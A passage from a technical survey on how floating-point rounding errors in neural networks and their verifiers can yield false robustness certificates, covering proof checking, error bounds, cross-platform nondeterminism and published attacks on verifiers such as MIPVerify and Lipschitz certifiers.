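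Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding but don't trace them to particular operations, so ordinary coding errors could also be responsible. Nine problems are too few to tell us much about how often this happens, but the results do show what verifiers currently give up to be sound. NeuralSAT, which doesn't round outwards, solved eight of the nine correctly and crashed on the other.

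Their direct test of a solver is weaker evidence. They gave Gurobi a system of six equations with sines and cosines and compared its solution with intervals from IBEX, an older solver with outward rounding. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the intervals, but only by 1 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which could matter only in a very close case.

### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users usually have to trust a verifier's claim that none exists. The verifier can instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check. It can then use floating-point arithmetic, however complex it is, because the checker will reject an invalid proof.

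Isac and colleagues did this for Marabou, a solver-based verifier that grew out of Reluplex. Marabou represents its problem as linear equations Ax = 0, with lower and upper bounds on every variable and a list of ReLU constraints. It splits ReLUs into their active and inactive cases until the linear part of every case has no solution. For each such case, the Farkas lemma provides a short proof in the form of a vector w for which wᵀAx is negative for every x within the bounds. Any solution would have Ax = 0, and therefore wᵀAx = 0, so none can exist within the bounds. Finding w can take a lot of work, but checking it takes one pass over the numbers. The checker computes wᵀA, then uses the upper bound for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for each with a negative one. If the total is negative, the case has no solution.

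Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, give a small example. The network's output is y = 2f₂ − f₁, where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of two ReLUs, and the aim is to prove that y never lies between 4 and 5. Marabou splits on the second ReLU, and in both cases w simply selects the equation

2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0.

If the second ReLU is inactive, f₂ = 0, and since f₁ ≥ 0 and y ≥ 4, the left side is at most −4. If it is active, f₂ is at most 1 for the given inputs, and the left side is at most −2. The left side therefore can't be 0 in either case.

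The first checker for these proofs was a C++ program that used floating point, so it was unclear whether the checker itself could be trusted. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with exact arithmetic. They also used Imandra to prove that if the checker accepts a proof, Marabou's problem has no solution. As part of this, they showed that the two cases of every split cover all the possibilities, so no counterexample is missed.

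Desmartin and colleagues tried the checker on proofs for networks with 137 ReLUs, which predict vehicle collisions, and networks with 32 ReLUs, which steer a robot. They left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes, and the checker accepted all 456 that they gave it. It took about 25 seconds per proof on average, while Marabou took about 5.5 seconds to find one. The C++ checker took a few hundredths of a second at most. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from storing the data in simple lists, which better data structures could fix. Network size is a bigger limitation, because the number of cases in a proof can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and the smallest of Tobler and colleagues' networks has 1,024 hidden neurons.

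The theorem also starts from the problem as Marabou wrote it down. Some of the problem's bounds on hidden neurons come from propagating the input bounds through the network. If rounding made one of these hidden-neuron bounds too tight, the checker could accept a valid proof about the wrong problem.

### What the verification competition can detect

The 2026 competition allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for claimed counterexamples, so two tools can give opposite answers to the same problem and both earn points. For scores around 1, this tolerance equals about 1,700 float32 unit roundoffs, enough to cover the ordinary accumulation of rounding errors in a small network. But the tolerance is absolute, and scores have no natural scale. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000 would leave every answer the same, but an output that had missed the condition by 0.1 would then miss it by only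 10⁻⁴. The same tolerance can therefore be strict for one network and lenient for another. In either case, it does not justify errors like MIPVerify's, where a neuron's value changed from 1 to 0.

A tool loses points for a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample, and this is a greater limitation than the tolerance. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers on the set of problems from which Tsao and Talbot later took their nine. Its competition settings included a search for adversarial examples and a mixed-integer solver. Tsao and Talbot got the false proofs when they used its default branch-and-bound method with the search turned off. A good search hides this kind of error by finding the counterexample before the faulty proof method can miss it. The remaining risk is in problems whose counterexamples are too hard for any search to find, where a false proof would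 probably go unnoticed.

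## How a network's floating-point execution departs from its real-number definition

A network's deviation is the difference between its floating-point result and its exact result for the same input. Even with identical weights, the deviation depends on the number format, the order of the additions, the software library and the chip. Exact fractions, outward rounding and checked proofs can make a verifier's own calculations trustworthy, but they don't remove the deviation, because they don't change how the network runs.

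### From one operation to a dot product

The standard model of floating-point error describes a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, written ∘, as

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a,

where fl(·) is the floating-point result. The relative error δ is at most the unit roundoff u. The absolute error η matters only for subnormal results, where no relative bound holds. Murray sets a to half the smallest positive number in the format, which is 2⁻¹⁵⁰ in float32 and 2⁻²⁵ in float16. For addition and subtraction η is always 0, because a subnormal sum of two floating-point numbers is itself a floating-point number.

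A neuron computes a dot product, so its errors compound. With three inputs and additions from left to right, and leaving out η, the result is

((w₁z₁(1 + ε₁) + w₂z₂(1 + ε₂))(1 + δ₂) + w₃z₃(1 + ε₃))(1 + δ₃).

Multiplying this out gives w₁z₁ three error factors, one from its own multiplication and two from the additions. With n inputs, no product gets more than n factors. Each factor lies between 1 − u and 1 + u, so n of them multiplied together differ from 1 by at most

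γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

It follows that

|fl(w·z) − w·z| ≤ γₙ·Σⱼ|wⱼzⱼ|,

plus a minute allowance for subnormal products. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, γₙ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in float32 and 0.47 in float16. If the absolute values of the products add up to 10, the float32 result is within 0.0005 of the exact one, but the float16 result could be off by 4.7.

Textbooks often replace γₙ with the slightly larger nu/(1 − nu), which *TAO* (2025) derives for sums. This formula requires nu < 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so in float16 nu is 1.5 and the formula doesn't apply. Murray's exact form still gives a valid bound there, but at about 3.5 it is too large to be useful.

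The float16 figures assume that the additions also run in float16. Many machine-learning chips multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32. A product of two 11-bit significands fits into float32's 24 bits, so the multiplications are exact. If the additions round as ordinary float32 additions do, the error factor for 784 inputs falls back to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, plus one float16 rounding when the chip stores the result.

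The bound holds for any order of addition, but some orders allow a tighter one. If the 784 products are added in pairs, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only ten additions. Including the factor from its own multiplication, each product has 11 factors, which lowers the float16 bound from 0.47 to 0.0054.

The total error can reach γₙ only if nearly all the rounding errors are as large as possible and have the same sign. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) therefore warns that worst-case analysis greatly overestimates the error of large low-precision computations. The alternative is to treat rounding errors as random with mean zero, so that they partly cancel. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues,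 2025) does this for whole networks, replacing n·u with roughly λ√n·u, where a larger λ makes the bound more likely to hold. For a layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, λ = 6 gives a bound of 168u instead of 784u, and this bound holds for the entire layer with a probability of at least 99.7%.

This assumption describes typical errors well but is a poor basis for a certificate. It provably holds for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, but ordinary hardware rounds to nearest and repeats the same error whenever it repeats a computation. An attacker can therefore look for an input on which the errors don't cancel.

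### Overflow and flushing to zero

The model fails when a result overflows. The exact value of 300 × 300 is 90,000, but the largest finite float16 number is 65,504, so the float16 result is infinity and no small δ accounts for the difference. Overflow can also depend on the order of operations. In float16, 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 is infinity when evaluated from left to right, but 60,000 if the subtraction comes first. A verifier that relies on the model must first prove that no input within ε causes overflow.

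When software flushes subnormal results to zero, the absolute error can be as large as the smallest number with a full-length significand, which is 2⁻¹²⁶ in float32, about 17 million times the usual limit of 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Flushing also introduces underflow error into additions and subtractions, which are otherwise exempt from it. For example, 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶ − 2⁻¹²⁶ should be 2⁻¹²⁷ but flushes to 0, so two different numbers have a difference of zero. A companion mode also treats subnormal operands as zero, so the network may not use its exact input.

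Murray tested TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning package, by running single multiplications and additions and comparing them with correctly rounded results. Its float16 arithmetic followed the standard model exactly. Its float32 and float64 arithmetic used both flushing modes, and TensorFlow had no supported way to turn them off. This violates the assumptions of a proof based on the standard model, but the proof needs only a small repair, because the absolute error of an n-input dot product grows only to about (2n − 1)·2⁻¹²⁶, which is roughly 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for 784 inputs.

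Flushing subnormal numbers to zero affects only networks that compute with extremely small numbers. One of the networks that defeated GloRo's certifier has scores wx and −wx with w = 2⁻¹²⁶. At x = 0.5, flushing turns both scores into 0, so they tie.

### Losing the Lipschitz bound

Rounding can also destroy the property on which Lipschitz certificates rest. Consider

f(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴.

In real arithmetic, (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32 it returns 0 at x = 1, as in the earlier false certificate, because the sum is a tie that rounds to 2²⁴. At the next float32 number, 1 + 2⁻²³, the sum is just past the tie and rounds to 2²⁴ + 2, so the result is 2. The output changes by 2 when the input changes by 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), a ratio of 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

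Float32 has finitely many numbers, so some finite Lipschitz constant holds for all of them, but it would be too large to be useful. With a constant of 2²⁴, a margin of 2 certifies a radius of about 10⁻⁷, which barely reaches the neighbouring numbers.

What survives is a weaker inequality. If the deviation is at most E at both x and x′, and f̂ is the floating-point version of f, then

|f̂(x) − f̂(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| + 2E.

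In the example, L and E are both 1, so the inequality allows the jump of 2. A certificate can use the inequality if E is valid for every input in the ball.

Trained networks show the same irregularity on a smaller scale. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed an image's most influential pixel by up to 10⁻⁶ in either direction. Every ReLU stayed in the same state, so in real arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly with the pixel. The computed scores fluctuated instead, and a tiny change to the pixel could cause a comparatively large change in the output.

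### Activation functions that round

Murray's fourth assumption, that the activation function is computed exactly, holds for ReLU, absolute value and hard tanh because their exact output for a floating-point input is always a floating-point number.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by α, and the product usually needs rounding. The common choice α = 0.01 has no exact binary representation, so float32 stores it as 0.00999999978. A verifier can avoid this representation error by defining α as the stored number, but the product still usually needs rounding. If α is a power of two, such as 1/4, multiplying by it changes only the exponent and is exact unless the result is subnormal.

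Sigmoid and tanh round in several places, and the size of the error depends on the program. Suppose a program computes tanh in float32 directly from its definition, (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ). At t = 10⁻⁸, both exponentials round to 1, so it returns 0 instead of 10⁻⁸, a relative error of 100%. At t = 100, eᵗ overflows, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN instead of 1. Good libraries use other formulas to avoid these errors. Beuzeville and colleagues assume that the relative error of an activation function is at most ℓu, where ℓ depends on the function and the software. For tanh in their set-up, they found ℓ = 2.

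*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) compares two libraries that provide exponentials for C programs. MUSL's documentation guarantees correct rounding for the square root but only small errors for other functions. CORE-MATH is designed to return correctly rounded results, and its algorithms have formal proofs. The C language leaves accuracy to the library, so the same source code and weights may produce different sigmoids on two systems.

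Correct rounding of each operation isn't enough to preserve a function's shape, however. SoftSign, a cheap substitute for sigmoid-like functions, is

φ(t) = t/(1 + |t|).

It never decreases in real arithmetic, and it uses only operations that IEEE arithmetic rounds correctly or computes exactly. Yet Manino and colleagues found that its float32 version does decrease in places:

| t | Computed SoftSign |
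|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

The second input is 15 + 3·2⁻²⁰. Adding 1 gives 16 + 3·2⁻²⁰, which lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up to 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰. This rounding makes the denominator too large, so the computed quotient is smaller than it was for the first input. The true function rises between these inputs, but by less than a fifth of the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers, so a single rounding can reverse the increase.

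The drop is only 6 × 10⁻⁸, but some verifiers assume that the function never decreases. LipSDP would assume that SoftSign's slopes lie between 0 and 1, but the slope between these two computed values is −1/48. A bound-propagation verifier that bounds a non-decreasing function by evaluating it at the two ends of an interval would get a lower bound above its upper bound here. Both methods remain valid for the real-number function, but they need an allowance for rounding to cover the computed one.

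### What changes the result when the weights stay the same

The order of addition varies the most. Processors have instructions that work on several float32 numbers at once, typically 4, 8 or 16 depending on the chip. A program that uses them keeps that many running totals and combines them at the end. Splitting the work between cores changes the order again. On graphics processors (GPUs), a method called split-K divides each long dot product into parts that run in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the choice between split-K and ordinary accumulation depends on input size.

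Many chips also have a fused multiply-add, which computes xy + z with one rounding instead of two, so its result can differ from that of a separate multiply and add. For example, if x = y = 1 + 2⁻¹² and z = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹) in float32, the exact product xy is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. Rounding the product first removes the last term, and adding z then gives 0. The fused operation keeps that term and returns 2⁻²⁴. The fused result is more accurate, and it stays within the γₙ bound because fusing only removes rounding steps.

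Winograd convolution is a more serious departure, because it computes different products. Suppose a filter (g₀, g₁, g₂) slides along four inputs d₀ to d₃. The direct method needs six multiplications for the two outputs, and Winograd's needs four. It computes the first output, d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂, as the sum of

(d₀ − d₂)·g₀, (d₁ + d₂)·(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 and (d₂ − d₁)·(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

Winograd convolution is algebraically exact, but it introduces an unwanted product, d₂g₀, that has to cancel. With inputs (1, 0, 2²⁵, 0) and filter (1, 0, 0), the correct output is 1. In float32, 1 − 2²⁵ rounds to −2²⁵, so the three terms are −2²⁵, 2²⁴ and 2²⁴, and the method returns 0. Direct convolution returns exactly 1, and the dot-product bound allows an error of less than 2 × 10⁻⁷. Thus γₙ covers every order of addition but not this algorithm. Jia and Rinard expect that verifiers which already account for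 rounding in dot products could extend their bounds to Winograd convolution, but how well that would work was an open question.

### How large the differences are

Jia and Rinard compared five ways of running a convolution in PyTorch: two on CPUs and three on GPUs, including Winograd's method. They ran the MNIST test images through only the first layer, before any activation function, and compared each result with that of matrix multiplication on a CPU. The differences usually varied in distribution between implementations, so a single linear layer is enough to make the implementations diverge. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, also note small differences between the libraries of Intel, NVIDIA and Apple.

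*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) reports the most extensive measurements on image classifiers. In one example, a network classified a picture of a shirt with confidence 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. That difference did not change the class, but the AMD processor gave a different class for an input that a search had placed near the decision boundary.

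Schlögl and colleagues ran trained networks in one version of TensorFlow on 75 platforms, 64 of them without a GPU. For the same network and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different outputs. Each platform without a GPU always reproduced its own results, but these platforms disagreed with one another, producing between 3 and 16 different outputs depending on the network. The main cause was that their processors differed in how many numbers a single instruction could process. Using more cores reduced the disagreement because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions. Nine processor designs produced five different outputs with two cores each, but three with 16.

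The GPUs were less predictable. Each gave results that no other GPU gave, and 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable even on the same machine. Before its first run, TensorFlow times several convolution algorithms on the GPU and picks the fastest for each layer. The timings vary, so TensorFlow does not always pick the same algorithms. In 33 runs on one GPU, Schlögl and colleagues saw six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs.

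One network, run in three floating-point formats across a set of ordinary processors, gave nine different outputs in float32, four in float64 and three in float16. Float16's coarse rounding can hide small disagreements between processors while moving every result further from the exact answer, so fewer different outputs do not mean greater accuracy.

They measured the size of a difference by counting how many leading significand bits agree. In tests on single convolutions, this count fell as the number of multiplications grew, and reached 0 at the largest number. They take a count of 0 to mean a difference of at least a factor of two, but the measure can exaggerate the difference. The neighbouring float32 numbers 0.99999994 and 1 have no stored significand bits in common, though they differ by only 6 × 10⁻⁸. The labels are a better guide to the practical effect, and they rarely changed on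 natural images.

The effect is more visible in language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models may answer the same question differently even when they always choose the most probable token. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the paper attributes this mainly to varying server load. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order of addition, so a user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service.

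These models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significand bits and a unit roundoff of 2⁻⁸. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied in bfloat16 and in float16, whose unit roundoff is one eighth as large. On mathematics and programming problems run on two or four GPUs, the variation was about 4.5 to 11 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16.

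*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, bfloat16 accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. These figures don't carry over to image classifiers, which output a single classification per image. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

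Programmers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote matrix routines whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch size, though they run about 20% slower. These routines make results repeatable on one type of GPU but not across types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* uses only IEEE-compliant fused multiply-adds and gets bit-identical results across GPU types. Repeatability gives a verifier one definite program to analyse, but that program still deviates from the real-number network.

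### Error analysis at a single input

Numerical analysts have extended the dot-product bound to whole networks in two ways. Beuzeville and colleagues use backward error, which asks whether the computed output is the exact output of a slightly different network. For a layer with weights W, n inputs z and an activation function φ, they show that the computed output is exactly

φ((W + ΔW)z), with |ΔW| ≤ about (n + ℓ/κ)·u·|W| in every entry.

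The n comes from the dot products and the ℓ from the activation function. The condition number of φ at the neuron's input t is κ = |t·φ′(t)/φ(t)|. It measures how strongly a small relative change in t affects φ(t), and dividing an error in the output by κ converts it into an equivalent change in the input. The same statement holds for every layer, so the computed output of a deep network is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights throughout.

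For tanh with ℓ = 2, the term ℓ/κ is about 3.6 at t = 1 but about 2,200 at t = 5, where the curve is so flat that only a large change in t could produce even a small error in the output. At t = 10, the true value is so close to 1 that float32 returns exactly 1. Because tanh never equals 1 for a real input, no change to the weights can produce this result, and the bound fails even though the output is accurate to about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

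A small backward error doesn't guarantee the right class. At x = 1, the float32 version of (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ returns 0, which is the exact answer if the first constant is 2²⁴ − 1. The constant has changed by a relative amount of only 6 × 10⁻⁸, but the output is off by 100%. At the next float32 number above 1, the result is almost exactly what a first constant of 2²⁴ + 1 would give. The two results match different networks, each very close to the original, so a certificate for one slightly altered network would not cover the float32 execution on all inputs.

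El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, bound the forward error instead, which is the deviation itself, relative to the exact value and separately for each neuron. Leaving out products of small errors, their bound is

κ_φ·κ_v·(error in the dot product + largest relative error in the previous layer) + error in φ.

Here κ_φ is the condition number of the activation function and κ_v is that of the dot product:

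κ_v = Σⱼ|wⱼzⱼ| / |Σⱼwⱼzⱼ|.

κ_v is 1 when a neuron adds 1,000 and 999, but 1,999 when it adds 1,000 and −999, because the errors are relative to numbers near 1,000 while the result is only 1. For a ReLU that stays inactive, κ_φ is 0 and the error disappears. This fits the measurements of Schlögl and colleagues, who found smaller differences between platforms after ReLU layers.

El arar and colleagues use the formula to save computing time. Their method runs a layer in low precision, estimates the condition numbers from the result, and repeats only the most sensitive dot products in higher precision. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks, this often gave a better balance between computation and accuracy than using one precision throughout. Because the condition numbers are estimated from rounded values, they are good enough for choosing a precision but not for a proof.

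Both analyses concern a single input, while a certificate needs a bound for every input in the ball. Murray notes that they also assume nothing overflows. Their error models are purely relative, so they don't cover underflow. Unlike Murray's own theory, they allow for rounding in the activation function, and he suggests using them to extend his theory to functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

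## False certificates produced by rounding in the network

Rounding changes the outputs of an ordinary float32 image classifier by far less than most of its margins, so it can make a certificate false only if the margin gets very close to zero somewhere within ε of the certified input. The risk therefore depends on how small a margin the verifier accepts.

### Why complete verifiers are exposed

A complete verifier goes all the way to the limit. Let f(x) be the smallest margin of a class t anywhere within ε of x, so that in real arithmetic x is robust for class t exactly when f(x) is positive. Jia and Rinard point out that f is continuous if the network is. It is positive at any robust input of class t and negative at any input with another class. Between two such inputs it must take every value in between, so for any positive number E, however small, some input x₀ has

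0 < f(x₀) < E.

This x₀ is robust, so a complete verifier has to certify it. But its ball contains an input x₁ with a margin below E, and a deviation larger than E can change the class of x₁.

Rounding can change the prediction even in the toy network with scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − 1). At the input (−0.5 + 2⁻²⁴, 2) with ε = 0.5, the smallest margin in the ball is 2⁻²⁴, at the point (−1 + 2⁻²⁴, 2). In exact arithmetic, class 1 scores 1 + 2⁻²⁴ at that point and class 2 scores 1. In float32, 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1, so the scores tie and the predicted class depends on how the program breaks ties.

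### An attack on a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard turned this argument into a search. Their target was MIPVerify, the verifier based on a mixed-integer solver, and they trained one small convolutional network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10 to be robust. The allowed change to each pixel value was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The search has three steps:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify certifies and dim it until MIPVerify is about to stop certifying it. The dimmed image is x₀.
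2. Use MIPVerify to find the image x₁ within the allowed change of x₀ that has almost the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels of x₁, keeping those that lower the margin as the running network computes it, until the class changes or the search gives up.

They tried 32 images from each dataset on five ways of running the convolutions in PyTorch. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases:

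| Convolution method | MNIST, successes out of 32 | CIFAR-10, successes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Winograd convolution, which has the largest rounding errors, was the easiest to exploit on both datasets.

Many of the failures reflect the solver's slowness more than the network's safety. MIPVerify often became extremely slow near the limit and ran out of time, which left x₁ with too large a margin (3.7 in one case). The search succeeded in all 35 cases where x₁ started with a computed margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and in 18 of them rounding had already changed the class before step 3 began.

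MIPVerify's solver rounds too, so some of these certificates may have been false even for the real-number network. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the solver's rounding from that of the network's. But the large differences between convolution methods suggest that the network's rounding mattered, since the verifier's analysis didn't depend on which method would run.

Jin and colleagues object that the dimmed images are synthetic, so the attack never refutes the certificate of an actual test image. Their own experiment tests certificates for unaltered MNIST images. They changed a copy of each image until the network classified it differently, measured its distance from the original, and used a verifier built on the Gurobi solver to check whether the original was robust at exactly that distance. None of the images was, but the verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 for an ordinarily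 trained network and 5,108 of 8,406 for a network whose hidden weights and biases they had forced to be positive.

This experiment is contrived too, because the attacker chooses the radius to the last digit. Murray also attributes these errors to the certifier's computation, not the network's. Neither attack refutes a certificate for a natural image at a radius fixed in advance.

### Does a conservative verifier have enough slack?

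An incomplete verifier usually stops certifying inputs well before the network's actual robustness limit, and that margin might be larger than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard tested this with CROWN, a bound-propagation method. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so their attack had no certified dimmed image to target.

They could still defeat CROWN by designing a two-class network themselves. The second score is always 10⁻⁷, and the first is the output u of a ReLU. They set the ReLU's bias so that its input never quite becomes positive within ε of a chosen x₀. CROWN proves that u stays at 0, which is below the second score, and so certifies x₀. When the network runs, rounding errors can push u above 10⁻⁷ and change the predicted class. They found inputs that did this on all five implementations.

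Scores this small would look suspicious, but an attacker can easily disguise them by multiplying both by 10⁷ and clipping them to the range from −2 to 2. The attacker can also spread the factor of 10⁷ over several layers that each multiply by 10. Jia and Rinard reject verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because whoever designs the network can make the rounding errors larger than any fixed allowance.

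Lipschitz certificates are also conservative, and Voráček and Hein (2022) explicitly supported the optimistic view for them in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. They estimate the rounding error at about 10⁻⁸ per layer in float32 and suggest treating it as an adversary that can add a change of that size to every layer. They argue that networks built for these certificates have small Lipschitz constants, so later layers would not magnify the changes much, and the errors "will likely be very small". They can't give one bound for all such networks, but they say a program could track the errors as the network runs.

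They were much more worried about randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote on their classes. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the certified radius. Their counterexample has a single number x as its input and votes for class 1 if

(x − a) + a = x.

In real arithmetic this is always true. In floating point it holds for practically every x made by adding noise to a, but it often fails when x is made by adding noise to another number, because subtracting a discards the last digits of x. With a = 210/255 ≈ 0.82, all the noisy copies of a passed the test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The method therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around a, although the input 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other class.

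The estimate for Lipschitz networks assumes that the numbers inside the network are of ordinary size. A network can violate this assumption if it contains large constants that cancel.

### Counterexamples at tiny radii

Murray tested whether the slack is enough, using Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier and the three float32 networks they had evaluated it on. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so rounding in the certifier couldn't cause a false certificate. The networks ran in standard float32, with every operation rounded separately.

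The first search checks only whether any counterexample exists. It starts from a test image, uses a standard attack to find a nearby point with a different class, and repeatedly halves the line between them. It stops at two points, x and x′, that the network classifies differently even though the certifier certifies x at a radius that reaches x′. It then moves x outwards as far as the certificate allows.

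Murray stopped this search after it had found 30 counterexamples for each of the three networks. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. An independent check in exact arithmetic confirmed the distance and the certificate for every pair.

Slack doesn't help at such small radii because it shrinks with ε and rounding error does not. Suppose the certifier uses a margin Lipschitz constant L, but the true margin falls at a rate of at most K. An input that only just passes the check margin > L·ε then has a reserve of about

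(L − K)·ε

left over at the edge of the ball. In the two-neuron network with L = 5.66 and K = 4.12, the reserve is 1.54·ε. If the rounding errors at x and x′ add up to 3 × 10⁻⁷, they can use up this reserve whenever ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A larger L would only move the threshold to a smaller ε.

The radii also followed the precision of the format. In float64 they ran from 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and in float16 from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. Float16's unit roundoff is 8,192 times that of float32, and its radii were roughly 4,500 to 10,000 times as large. (Converting the weights to float16 also rounds them, which adds to the discrepancy.)

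These counterexamples show that a conservative Lipschitz certificate is not automatically safe, but nobody certifies images at a radius of 10⁻⁶. The smallest standard radius for these networks is 0.141, about 70,000 times the largest float32 radius in the search. Ordinary image files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so two different images are at least 1/255 ≈ 0.004 apart, which is farther than the pairs in these float32 counterexamples.

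### No counterexamples for ordinary networks at standard radii

The second search was closer to what a user of the certifier would care about. It started from unaltered test images, used the standard radii from Tobler and colleagues' evaluation, and required every pixel value of x′ to be one of the 256 levels. For each certified image, Murray ran a gradient-based attack with 200 steps and five restarts. After every step, the program rounded the candidate to the nearest allowed image, moved it back inside the ball if necessary, and classified it with the float32 network.

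The search found no counterexample for any of the three networks, which together have about 22,500 certified test images. Rounding errors at x and x′ could refute one of these certificates only if they exceeded the amount by which x passed the check plus the slack from overestimating the Lipschitz constant. At these radii the slack is large, and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

### Networks with cancelling constants

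Murray then gave the adversary control of the weights. The altered MNIST network adds B = 10⁶ to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer, and a new bias in the output layer subtracts what this constant contributes to each score. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel except for a small difference, which remains because the constant keeps every ReLU in that layer active, including those that would otherwise output 0. Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier uses the same constants as before. Tobler and colleagues' proof covers only networks without biases, but the mathematics of the certificate is the same for networks with biases.

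In float32 the constants don't cancel exactly. Between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, a range that includes 10⁶, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625 apart. Adding 10⁶ to a hidden value of 1.03 should give 1,000,001.03, but float32 rounds this to 1,000,001. Subtracting 10⁶ afterwards gives 1 instead of 1.03.

Errors of this size can change the predicted class. Suppose the score of class 1 is the sum of two hidden values, both 1.03, and the score of class 2 is a single hidden value, 2.04. In real arithmetic, class 1 wins by 2.06 to 2.04. After the constants are added, float32 stores the hidden values as 1,000,001, 1,000,001 and 1,000,002.0625. After the output layer subtracts the constants, the scores are 2 and 2.0625, and class 2 wins.

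The real networks have 128 neurons in that layer, so each score is a weighted sum of 128 such numbers. The multiplications and additions also round. Altogether, the constant increases the deviation of the network's outputs by a factor of about a million.

Murray repeated the second search on the altered networks, again with unaltered test images, standard radii and 256 levels per pixel value:

| Dataset | Radius ε | Added constant | Float32 spacing at that size | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
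|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10⁶ | 0.0625 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 × 10⁶ | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 × 10⁶ | 0.25 | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network classifies 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000. The other two networks lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. A user who looked only at test accuracy and certificates would not notice the alteration.

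### How much this matters for ordinary networks

For an ordinary float32 network at an ordinary radius, the evidence supports Voráček and Hein's expectation that rounding is negligible. The known false certificates for such networks need a specially prepared image, a radius chosen to fit the attack, or a radius too small to matter. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no certified system in actual use, so these attacks had no known practical targets at the time.

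Both of Murray's searches are incomplete, however, so finding no counterexample for an image doesn't prove that none exists, and the counts of 24, 204 and 370 are lower bounds. The second search also covered only float32. For a network that rounds every operation to float16, the largest radius from the first search is about one-sixteenth of the standard CIFAR-10 radius, a far smaller gap than the earlier factor of 70,000. Some data, such as the physics measurements in another of Murray's test sets, isn't limited to 256 levels, so two real inputs can be extremely close together.

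The more serious objection is that a real-arithmetic certifier can't distinguish an ordinary network from an altered one, because both have the same Lipschitz constants and almost the same margins. The certificates for the ordinary networks appear to hold because their rounding errors happen to be small, but the certifier never checks their size.

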